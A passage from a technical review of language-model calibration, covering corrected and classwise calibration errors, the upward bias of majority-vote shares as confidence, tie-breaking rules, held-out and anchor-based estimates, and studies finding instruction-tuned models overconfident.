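| Classwise | 0.994 | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.992 | 0.875 | 0.873 |

With five bins, correcting the error changes the single model's correlation from negative to weakly positive, while the classwise error is strongly correlated throughout.

A high correlation with classification error doesn't prove that a calibration measure is good. The corrected error contains the error rate, so some correlation is built in, and a measure that only counted wrong answers would have a correlation of 1. A better test is whether the ranking of checkpoints stays the same when the number of bins changes. The single model's rankings with 20 bins and with 5 bins have a correlation of 0.660 under the standard measure, 0.642 under the corrected one and 0.997 under the classwise one. Lu and colleagues conclude that truthful errors remain stable across bin choices.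 That is right for the classwise error, but in this comparison the corrected error is no more stable than the standard measure it is meant to replace.

The small biases that remain after temperature scaling probably explain much of this too. Lu and colleagues checked that the checkpoints' errors are about what the theory predicts for calibrated models. But with five bins, a checkpoint with a bias of one percentage point in every bin needs an average q² 0.1 higher to offset it. With 20 bins, the same bias adds only a quarter as much, which fits the stronger correlation there.

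### What the classwise error can miss

The classwise error is stable partly because errors in opposite directions cancel in each class's top bin. With 5,000 test images and 100 classes, each class has about 50 images, but each of its 20 bins holds 250, so almost every sizeable probability that a model gives to a class lands in the top bin.

Suppose the informed forecaster with 100 classes reports 99 percent and 1 percent when the true probabilities are 90 and 10 percent. In a batch of 10,000 cases with 20 bins, each class's top bin contains about 100 cases where his report is nine points too high and about 100 where it is nine points too low. These errors offset each other, so his expected classwise error is only about 9 percent higher than the honest forecaster's. His corrected confidence error is 22 times the honest forecaster's, because that measure uses only his top answers, which are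 all overconfident.

The bins cause the fault, and the truthfulness proof doesn't require the classwise error to use them. A scorer can use more bins than there are classes, which begins to separate high reports from low ones. Another option is to average the two-bin error of Hartline and colleagues over the classes. The random boundary between the two bins almost always falls between 1 and 99 percent, and the overconfident forecaster's expected error rises to about ten times the honest forecaster's.

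For models that are all close to calibrated, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* suggests looking at accuracy and calibration error together, which requires no new measure. The set of models that no other model beats on both rarely changes with the number of bins, even when the ranking by calibration error alone does.

### Models that are far from calibrated

Both repairs are truthful for any forecaster, however badly calibrated, but Lu and colleagues restrict the use of the ranking theorem to predictors that are close to calibrated. Image classifiers meet this condition after temperature scaling, but many language models do not meet it after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

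According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer worsens their calibration, even when accuracy improves. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compared open models with their instruction-tuned versions on exam questions in several languages. The tuned versions were more overconfident in every language, including ones the tuning data probably didn't contain.

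Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, may contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Tuned models also give an answer more confidence when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so at least one of the two confidences must be wrong.

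Large calibration biases outweigh the accuracy term. Damani and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.37 after training only for correctness. If a model's confidence and accuracy differ by that much on average over ten bins of equal size, the bias adds at least 0.37²/10, or about 0.014, to the corrected error on 1,000 questions, while the correction can never exceed 0.001. The measure will then rank such models almost entirely by how miscalibrated they are, and a much more accurate model can easily come last.

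That is the right result for someone who will use the confidences as stated. A developer who can adjust them should first recalibrate each model on separate questions with known answers, then compare the corrected errors. If recalibration isn't possible, the average confidence loss is better for choosing between models because it gives accuracy the same weight at every batch size.

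## Turning repeated draws into a confidence

A language model that writes only an answer gives no confidence to score. A common substitute is to sample m answers to the same question and use the vote share of the winner, which is the fraction of draws that gave the most common answer. This share estimates the model's probability of giving its most likely answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is correct. The estimate is too high on average, because the same draws both choose the winner and measure its support.

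### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting over draws under the name self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and random sampling makes the reasoning differ from run to run. The method counts only the final answers and returns the most common one. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning should agree on an answer more often than faulty ones.

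On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B had an accuracy of 56.5 percent with a single response in which it always picked the likeliest next word. Voting over 40 draws per question raised the accuracy to 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the whole response, adjusted for length, gave nearly the same result, 74.1 percent, because the weights were so similar.

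Wang, Wei and colleagues also noticed that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the draws agreed with the most common answer, and suggested using this share to estimate uncertainty. They recommended starting with 5 or 10 draws, since most of the gain in accuracy comes early. But with so few draws, the vote share can be far too high when two answers are almost equally likely.

### Why the winning share is too high

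If an answer is chosen before sampling, its share of the votes is an unbiased estimate of its probability, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 gets half of the votes on average. The winner is only known after the votes are counted, and its share is at least as large as that of the model's most likely answer, and larger whenever another answer wins outright by chance. So on average the winning share is higher than the most likely answer's probability, unless no other answer can win outright.

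Suppose a model gives each of two answers half of the time. With one draw, the winning share is always 1. With four draws, the votes split 4–0 with probability 1/8, 3–1 with probability 1/2 and 2–2 with probability 3/8. The expected winning share is

(1/8)(1) + (1/2)(0.75) + (3/8)(0.5) = 0.6875.

| Draws | Expected winning share (true value 0.5) | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 50% |
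| 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 24.6% |
| 40 | 0.56 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 8.0% |

Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, derives the bias for questions with two answers and shows that it is largest when they are equally likely. For an even number of draws it is then

½ × C(m, m/2) / 2^m,

where C(m, m/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the m draws. This is exactly half the chance of a tie. It is never more than 1/√(2πm), so 64 draws are enough to keep the bias below five percentage points, but getting it below one point takes about 1,600.

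The bias falls quickly as the gap between the two answers' probabilities grows. If the model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the expected share of the more frequent answer in ten draws is 0.647. At 80 and 20 percent, it is less than 0.802.

The overestimate grows when there are more possible answers. With two draws over four equally likely answers, the draws match a quarter of the time, so the top answer's expected share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, against a true value of 0.25. With four draws, it is still 0.53. This is partly because the top answer always has at least one vote, so its share of m draws can't be lower than 1/m, however unsure the model is.

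### Which draws agree

Counting votes requires deciding which answers are the same. Exact text matching works for option letters and numbers, but it fails on longer answers, which can mean the same thing in different words (Oh and Lee, 2025, *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*). If all m draws are worded differently, each answer gets one vote and a share of 1/m, even if they all mean the same thing.

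The confidence also depends on how unreadable outputs are counted. If ten draws give A four times, B twice and something unreadable four times, A's share is 0.4 of all draws but 0.67 of the valid ones. A program that counts every unreadable output as the same blank answer will report a tie between A and the blank.

How unusable outputs are counted can matter more than sampling error. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) compared leaving unusable outputs out of the vote with counting them all as votes for the same wrong answer. The choice changed voting accuracy by at most 0.30 percentage points on two benchmarks with few unusable outputs, but by up to 49.11 points in a collection where 22.64 percent of outputs were unusable.

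### Ties between vote counts

A tied vote doesn't show that the model gives the answers equally often. Four draws from a model that answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time will still split evenly 34.6 percent of the time.

Ties are less common on real questions, where one answer often has a clear lead. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) found them in 4.33 to 5.08 percent of majority votes. Its method has the model rank several answers in each draw, which reduced ties to between 2.29 and 4.33 percent. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) notes that ties still occur with 10 to 50 draws and considers three ways to handle them: drawing until one answer leads, picking one of the tied answers at random, or reporting no consensus.

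The table shows what these and two other rules do in the four-draw example, where the likelier answer has a probability of 0.6.

| Rule for a 2–2 tie | Vote returns the likelier answer | Expected vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical, likelier answer listed first | 82.1% | 0.70 |
| Alphabetical, likelier answer listed second | 47.5% | 0.70 |
| Random | 64.8% | 0.70 |
| First drawn | 64.8% | 0.70 |
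| One extra draw | 68.3% | 0.74 |
| No consensus | 72.6% of the runs that give an answer | 0.81 |

The alphabetical rule can be worse than a single draw, which would return the likelier answer 60 percent of the time. If a test lists its options in random order, the good and bad cases average 64.8 percent, the same as random picking. But the bias remains on any one question, and running the vote again doesn't remove it.

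Taking the tied answer that came up first is equivalent to picking at random if the draws are independent, because every order of the same votes is equally likely. It also needs no random numbers, so anyone with the stored draws can reproduce the result. But the draws must be stored in the order they were sampled. *COMED* (2026), which combines answers from several models, uses this rule. One variant lists the lead model's votes before those of the verifying models, and the paper acknowledges that ties can then favour the lead model's answers.

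None of these three rules affects the reported confidence, because both tied answers have a share of 0.5. The extra draw improves the choice of answer, but it also turns every 2–2 split into 3–2, which raises the share from 0.5 to 0.6. In the example with two equally likely answers, this increases the expected share from 0.6875 to 0.725. A simple way to avoid the added bias is to use the extra draw only to choose the answer and report the share from the original four draws. Discarding ties biases the share more than the extra draw does, since only the runs with clearer agreement are left.

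With more draws, the tie-breaking rule usually matters less. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) recomputed all of its majority votes with random tie-breaking, and the ratio it studies changed by at most 0.009.

Someone who has stored the draws can also average over the random choices instead of making them. If the correct answer is one of t tied leaders, Gui and colleagues count the vote as 1/t correct, the chance that a random pick would be right. Splitting credit this way is harmless when measuring average accuracy, but it would let forecasters evade a calibration measure. Gui and colleagues also calculate the exact average result of a vote of, for example, nine draws over every possible choice of nine from the stored ones. With 80 stored draws there are more than 200 billion such choices, so their program uses the answer counts instead of listing them.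 It was faster than averaging 2,000 random choices in 14 of 15 tests.

### Choosing on one block and measuring on another

Using separate draws to choose the answer and to measure its support removes the upward bias. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) build their Sem-ECE framework on this idea in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. A language model first groups the draws by meaning. The chosen answer is the most common one in the first block of draws, and the confidence is the share of a second block that gives the same answer. Because the second block is a fresh sample that wasn't used to choose the answer, this share is an unbiased estimate of that answer's probability.

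But the answer chosen from the first block is sometimes not the model's most likely one. The held-out share then correctly measures that answer's lower probability, so on average it underestimates the top answer's probability. The plain vote share is biased upward, and both biases depend mainly on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers.

Call their probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let m be the number of draws that choose the answer. Define

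g = (p₁ − p₂) × √(m/(p₁ + p₂)),

which measures the gap relative to the noise in the vote. When the gap is small, the biases are approximately

upward, for the vote share: √((p₁ + p₂)/m) × (φ(g) − gΦ(−g))

downward, for the held-out share: √((p₁ + p₂)/m) × gΦ(−g),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(−g) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below −g. In other words, Φ(−g) is roughly the chance that the runner-up wins the vote, and the downward bias is that chance times the gap.

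If the two answers are equally likely, g is zero and so is the downward bias, because either choice has the same probability. The upward bias is then at its largest. As the gap grows, the upward bias falls and the downward bias at first rises, until they are equal at g ≈ 0.612. With ten draws to choose the answer, this corresponds to probabilities of about 60 and 40 percent. For large gaps, both biases shrink exponentially and the choice of method makes no difference.

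This comparison doesn't count the extra draws in the held-out method's second block. The next table fixes the total at 20 draws for each method, on a question with two answers and with ties broken at random. The vote share uses all 20, while the held-out method chooses an answer from ten draws and measures that answer's share of the other ten.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Expected vote share | Expected held-out share |
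|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.597 | 0.512 |
| 0.60 | 0.621 | 0.547 |
| 0.70 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.788 |

With this budget, the held-out share is less biased only when the answers are closer than about 56 to 44. It is also noisier, because it is computed from only ten draws. At 50–50 it has no bias, but its root-mean-square error is 0.16, against 0.11 for the vote share. For a single question, the vote share is therefore often the better estimate of the top answer's probability. Holding out draws is more useful for averages over many questions, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

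A user may care more about the probability of the answer they were given than about that of the model's most likely answer. The held-out share is an unbiased estimate of this probability. If the model gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a vote of 20 draws picks the less likely one about 19 percent of the time, so the returned answer has an average probability of 0.563. The vote share averages 0.621, nearly six points too high.

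### Five commercial models

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large. They drew 50 answers per question on SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and PopQA (questions about obscure people and things). The plain vote share used all 50 draws. For the held-out share, they split the draws into two blocks of 25 and averaged over ten random splits. The table gives the ten-bin calibration error against correctness, first for the vote share and then for the held-out share.

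| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.198 → 0.179 | 0.470 → 0.452 | 0.272 → 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.353 → 0.345 | 0.457 → 0.440 | 0.397 → 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.181 → 0.172 | 0.536 → 0.523 | 0.313 → 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.365 → 0.349 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.313 → 0.302 |
| Mistral Large | 0.522 → 0.512 | 0.687 → 0.675 | 0.480 → 0.474 |

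Holding out draws reduced the overall error in all 15 comparisons, but never by more than two percentage points. The reduction came mostly from close questions, as the theory predicts. Where the top two answers were less than 14 points apart, the error usually fell by about five points. Cutting the number of draws from 50 to 10 widened the gap between the two errors, raising one and lowering the other, also as predicted.

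In 12 of the 15 comparisons, the held-out share also had a lower error than the confidence the models stated in words. Two of the exceptions were large. Claude's held-out share had an error of 0.345 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.203 for its stated confidence, and 0.389 on PopQA, compared with 0.277.

The lower calibration errors are weaker evidence for the held-out method than they look. The theorem that predicts them assumes that a model's repeated answers match each other more often than they are correct. In that case, anything that lowers confidence slightly also lowers the calibration error. In the researchers' own check, Mistral Large's error fell by the same amount as its average confidence on all three benchmarks, to four decimal places. Subtracting about a point from every answer's confidence would have lowered the error as much. If a model's answers were correct more often than they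 matched each other, holding out draws would raise the error, because the upward bias of the vote share would help.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that a lower calibration error can be misleading for gaps above the 0.612 threshold. In that range, the held-out method gives a smaller error than the vote share, but the vote share's error is closer to the one the model would have if its answer probabilities were known exactly.

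Averaging over splits also has a drawback, because different splits can choose different answers and the average may not be the confidence in any one of them. That is acceptable when measuring a model's calibration, but a system that shows users an answer with a confidence should choose the answer once and measure the confidence in that answer.

### Agreement with a fixed answer

The first block can be a single response instead of a vote. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) call this response the anchor and check whether later draws agree with it. Since the anchor is fixed before those draws, the fraction that agree is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the anchor's answer, even with a single later draw, when the estimate can only be 0 or 1. Counting the anchor itself as a vote would bias the estimate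 upward. For an answer with a probability of 0.5, counting the anchor and one later draw gives an expected share of 0.75, as in the two-draw vote.

This method estimates the probability of the anchor, which may not be the model's most likely answer. If the model gives two answers 60 and 40 percent of the time, the anchor's probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, lower than the top answer's 0.6. The held-out share comes closer to 0.6 because its anchor is chosen by vote.

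Zollo and colleagues' method needs only one response to each new question. To set it up, they collect an anchor and one later draw on each of many questions, and they record a score for the anchor, such as the probability that the model gave to its words. Whether the anchor and the later draw agree is weak evidence about a single question, but agreement across many questions shows how often answers with similar scores recur. From these data, they fit a rising step function that converts the score into a rate of agreement, and they use it to turn the score of a new response into a confidence.

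The resulting confidence provably becomes calibrated to the rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, even if the original score is poor. However, the bound on the calibration error shrinks slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes more than 64 times as many questions. The later draws must also use the same sampling settings as the behaviour of interest. In the experiments, the later draws were slightly more random than the anchors, so the agreement rate describes the more random setting.

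Whether an estimate is biased also affects how best to divide a fixed number of draws among questions. Nowak considers estimating how often a draw disagrees with the model's most likely answer, across many yes-or-no questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce the bias of the vote share, so each question needs many draws. With 10,000 draws in total, his bound on the typical error is lowest, at about 0.06, with about 63 questions and 160 draws for each. Agreement with an anchor is unbiased, so the same 10,000 draws could cover 5,000 questions with two draws each, for a standard error of at most 0.007. But this would estimate how often two draws disagree with each other, which is generally more often than a draw disagrees with the most likely answer.

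### Smoothing the counts

Another way to lower the vote share is to add imaginary votes. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, a 2025 paper, gives the formula for a symmetric Dirichlet prior, an assumption about the answer probabilities that treats all k answers alike before any draws. If an answer gets v of the m votes, its most probable value given the votes is

(v + α − 1) / (m + kα − k),

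where α sets the strength of the prior. With α = 1 this is the ordinary vote share, and with α = 2 it adds one vote to every answer. As *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* shows, the winner stays the same because every answer gets the same addition. Ties stay ties for the same reason.

When two answers are equally likely, adding one vote to each lowers the top answer's expected share from 1 to 0.67 with one draw, and from 0.62 to 0.60 with ten. These shares are still above the true probability of 0.5, and answers the model is sure of now get too little confidence. If the model always gives the same answer, that answer's confidence after ten draws is 11/12, or about 0.92, instead of 1.

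The correction is right on average if the assumed spread of answer probabilities matches the questions. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the probability of the first is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 across questions. Then an answer that received v of m votes has an average probability of exactly (v + 1)/(m + 2), even if the same draws were used to choose it as the winner. The correction therefore needs no held-out draws, but it does require knowing how the model's answer probabilities vary between questions and how many answers are possible. For free text, the number of possible answers is a guess, and the confidence depends heavily on it. With 100 possible answers and one added vote for each, ten unanimous draws would give a confidence of 11/110, or 10 percent.

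## When agreement among draws predicts correctness

Even if a user knows a model's exact answer distribution on a question, the distribution's highest probability, c, works as a reported confidence only if it is confidence calibrated. Checking this requires knowing some correct answers.

### What unlimited draws leave open

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability s on each independent draw, a vote over more and more draws becomes almost certainly right when s is above one half and almost certainly wrong when s is below it, as Liu (2026) explains in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. A model with s = 0.7 and one with s = 0.3 both split their votes 70 to 30, so no number of draws can show which side is right.

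Calibration is therefore a property of a set of questions. Suppose a model's answers split 70 to 30 on each of 1,000 questions. The model is calibrated if s is 0.7 on 700 of them and 0.3 on the other 300. If s is instead 0.3 on 500 of them and 0.7 on the rest, the top answer has 70 percent of the votes on every question but is right on only half of them.

In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Liu's data contain many cases close to this. Qwen2.5-7B was given 8,192 question-sentence pairs from the QNLI dataset and judged twice whether each sentence answers its question. The two judgments matched 99.4 percent of the time. By Liu's counts, matching judgments were right 84.4 percent of the time and a single judgment 84.2 percent, so agreement was almost no help in predicting correctness.

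This is partly because Liu ran the test at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and low values favour the most likely words. If a one-word answer has a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 and its only rival has 0.3, the model gives the first answer 98.6 percent of the time at temperature 0.2, even though that answer is no more likely to be right. So a vote share that is calibrated at one temperature can be badly overconfident at another.

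### Why a base model might be calibrated

A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of ordinary text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose a reason why such a model's vote shares might be calibrated without training for calibration. They group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and take the total probability of the largest group as c.

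The argument starts from the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose that on questions with c = 0.7, the top answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could then lower its loss by making every wording of its top answer a little less likely on those questions. Multiply the probabilities of those wordings by eᵗ and rescale everything to sum to 1. If the top answer is right a fraction a of the time, the average loss changes by

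log(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t.

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. The expression is convex in t, so some value of t lowers the loss exactly when c and a differ. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best t is about −0.44, which moves the confidence to exactly 0.6 and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is confidence calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

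The second step assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, an assumption supported by proofs of weaker statements. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has to start lowering the chance of "Paris" with the first token. To do that, it needs an estimate of how often each possible continuation will end in its top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra computation is enough to make the adjustment if those estimates are available. The adjustment should therefore be easy to learn when the model can estimate how its own answers are distributed, even if it can't tell which answer is right.

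The theory therefore predicts calibration when training uses this logarithmic loss, the test questions resemble the training text, and the model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions fail the second condition, so miscalibration there would not contradict the theory. The argument applies only to confidence in the top answer, because full calibration would require far more adjustments than a model could learn.

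### Instruction tuning and chain-of-thought reasoning

Two common practices break these conditions. Instruction tuning often rewards preferred answers instead of minimizing the logarithmic loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its working first, breaks the third condition on hard problems, because the model can't predict its final answer before doing the work. Models may still be calibrated in these cases, but the theory no longer gives a reason to expect it.

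Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, using two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Model size made little difference to calibration, and more accurate models were no better calibrated.

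Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after training to imitate example answers, still under the logarithmic loss. It became significantly miscalibrated after further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on mathematics. On the school problems of GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often received only a modest share of the votes. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition problems, so no single correction to the vote share would fix both errors.

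The researchers also tested the third condition directly. They trained small add-ons for five base models to predict the models' own final answers on GSM8K from the question alone. This test is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Across three answer styles, the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, though all 15 data points come from one model family and one dataset.

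The evidence that base models are calibrated is strong, but most people use instruction-tuned models, often ones that reason before answering. For those models, we can only find out whether agreement predicts correctness by measuring it.

### High agreement and high error rates

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants took 50 draws per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

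The rank correlation between a question's vote share and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models. These correlations are stronger than they look, because even a perfectly calibrated confidence correlates only moderately with an outcome that is either right or wrong. For example, if a calibrated model's confidences were spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, the correlation would be one third.

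Error rates at high agreement are a clearer test. A calibrated model should be wrong at most 20 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of its draws agree, but the error rate is higher than that in all the GPQA results.

| GPQA Diamond, 50 draws | Average vote share | Majority right | Rank correlation | Wrong at 80% agreement or more | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 0.36 |
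| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answers | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 | 39% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 36% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 48% | 0.41 |

The largest model's draws agreed with each other most often, but the model was no more accurate than the mini version. On 77 percent of its results, at least 80 percent of the draws agreed, and almost half of those majorities were wrong. In every row, the calibration error is close to the gap between the average vote share and the accuracy, so most of that error is general overconfidence.

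The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions and one prompt, drawing 20 answers to each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average vote share, 0.89 compared with 0.82, although both models were 48 percent accurate.

Chance in the sampling doesn't explain these errors. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56 percent, and GPT-4.1 mini on only 35 percent. A model that favours one position in the list can produce high agreement without favouring any particular answer. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, which would make the models look worse than they are.

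In a smaller check with ten draws on each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average vote share of 0.94 but an accuracy of 58 percent. Different models also made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their overall preferences for particular options would predict.

### When voting makes most questions worse

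In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, with 64 draws per question at temperature 0.7. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Yet it raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

A perfectly calibrated model could produce that combination. Suppose a model's answer probabilities on every question are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each answer is right that often. A single draw is right with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Unlimited voting always returns the top answer, which is right 40 percent of the time. Average accuracy rises by ten percentage points, even though voting removes any chance of a right answer on the other 60 percent of questions. Voting will reduce the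 chance of a right answer on most questions whenever the top answer is wrong on most of them.

Bahuguna's breakdown by vote share is stronger evidence of miscalibration.

| Vote share of the most common answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: right | Llama: questions | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

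Very high agreement was somewhat informative for Qwen, but even then its answers were right little more than half the time. For Llama, agreement was uninformative. Its accuracy was lowest in the group with the highest agreement, but it answered only 35 questions in that group, 10 of them correctly, so the differences between groups could easily be chance. Llama was also barely better than guessing on this test, so there was little variation in accuracy for agreement to predict.

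The tie-breaking method doesn't explain the result. Bahuguna first broke ties alphabetically, then recomputed Qwen's votes 5,000 times, breaking ties at random. Voting hurt on between 109 and 113 of the 198 questions every time.

Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop drawing, because early draws are good evidence of what later draws will be. Bahuguna tried accepting the most common answer among the first eight draws if at least 75 percent of them agreed, and voting over all 64 otherwise. For Qwen, this used 63 percent as many draws with almost the same accuracy, 36.8 percent. Ding found that stopping once a consensus formed saved 60 percent of draws at the same error rate.

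The probability of the final answer letter doesn't help choose between disagreeing draws either. When a Qwen draw contradicted the majority, its letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next most likely letter. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the written reasoning has already settled the answer by then, so the letter's probability doesn't reflect any doubt about whether the reasoning was sound.

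Bahuguna leaves open why agreement fails. One possible factor is how often wrong answers agree, since scattered wrong answers rarely win a vote. In an example from Gui and colleagues, 12 of a question's stored draws are wrong. The expected accuracy of a vote is 20.5 percent if all 12 give the same answer and 97.8 percent if they all differ. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to agree, but its evidence that this harms voting is only suggestive (p = 0.10).

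Stronger models make fewer mistakes but still repeat them. Bahuguna cites a 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of their errors came with at least 80 percent agreement across rewordings of the question. These consistent errors were only about 6 percent of all answers, so a highly consistent answer from these models was still usually right.

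### What two labelled calls reveal

Liu shows how much someone can learn about voting from only two draws per question, if the right answers are known. As before, s is the chance that a draw is right, and it varies between questions. The share of single draws that are right gives the average of s, written μ, and the share of questions on which both draws are right gives the average of s², written ν.

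A vote of three draws is right with probability 3s² − 2s³. Two draws don't reveal the average of s³, but μ and ν limit its range, so the accuracy of three votes must lie between

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

This range can't be narrowed without more information. A majority vote of three draws is certain to be more accurate than a single draw if the range's lower limit is above μ. This is equivalent to pairs of draws with exactly one right answer being more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers.

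Liu tested the rule with Llama 3.1-8B at a temperature of 2, on the task of deciding whether two questions from the QQP dataset meant the same thing. Of 6,144 pairs of draws, 2,310 had exactly one right answer and 966 had none, so the rule predicted a gain. Allowing for sampling error, it guaranteed a gain of at least 0.70 percentage points. When Liu added a third draw on 1,024 of the cases, the observed gain was 3.22 points. For Qwen on QNLI at the lower temperature, only 51 pairs had one right answer and 1,272 had none. Because so few pairs disagreed, Liu could rule out a gain of half a point or more from three or five votes.

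Two draws give much looser bounds on the accuracy of unlimited voting than on the accuracy of three votes. In the Llama example, where μ is 0.655 and ν is 0.467, Liu's formulas put the accuracy of three votes between 67.2 and 73.5 percent and the accuracy of unlimited voting between 39 and 100 percent. The accuracy of unlimited voting depends on how many questions have s just above or just below one half, which μ and ν barely constrain.

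These guarantees assume that draws on the same question are independent, and they cover the accuracy of the vote, not the calibration of the vote share. They also require known right answers, and anyone who has those can use them to correct the vote share directly.

### Recalibrating vote share on labelled questions

Recalibration changes the model's confidence but not its answers. For each labelled question, the developer takes m draws and records the winning answer's vote share v and whether that answer was right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0). The developer then chooses the function f that minimizes the average Brier loss, (f(v) − z)². Under this loss, the best value of f at each vote share is the fraction of winning answers with that share that were right.

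Labelled questions are limited, so the function needs some restriction. Isotonic regression allows any step function that never falls as v rises, and merges neighbouring levels whose accuracies are in the wrong order. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

Isotonic regression on the three groups in Bahuguna's data would merge Qwen's two lower groups. Qwen's corrected confidence would be 30 percent when the vote share is below 75 percent and 53 percent otherwise. Llama's would be 30 percent in the lowest group and 32 percent in the other two. Both models would then be calibrated on these questions, but Llama's confidence would always be close to its overall accuracy, whatever the vote share.

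Recalibration can thus remove general overconfidence like GPT-4.1's and correct the average bias from counting a limited number of draws, as long as new questions get the same number of draws. It can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same vote share. Recalibrating with an increasing function also never reverses the order of two questions by confidence, so it can't fix a weak ranking.

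Without labels, only part of this correction is possible. Zollo and colleagues calibrate confidence to the rate of agreement, and they note that closing the remaining gap between agreement and correctness requires a separate assumption, which their method doesn't supply.

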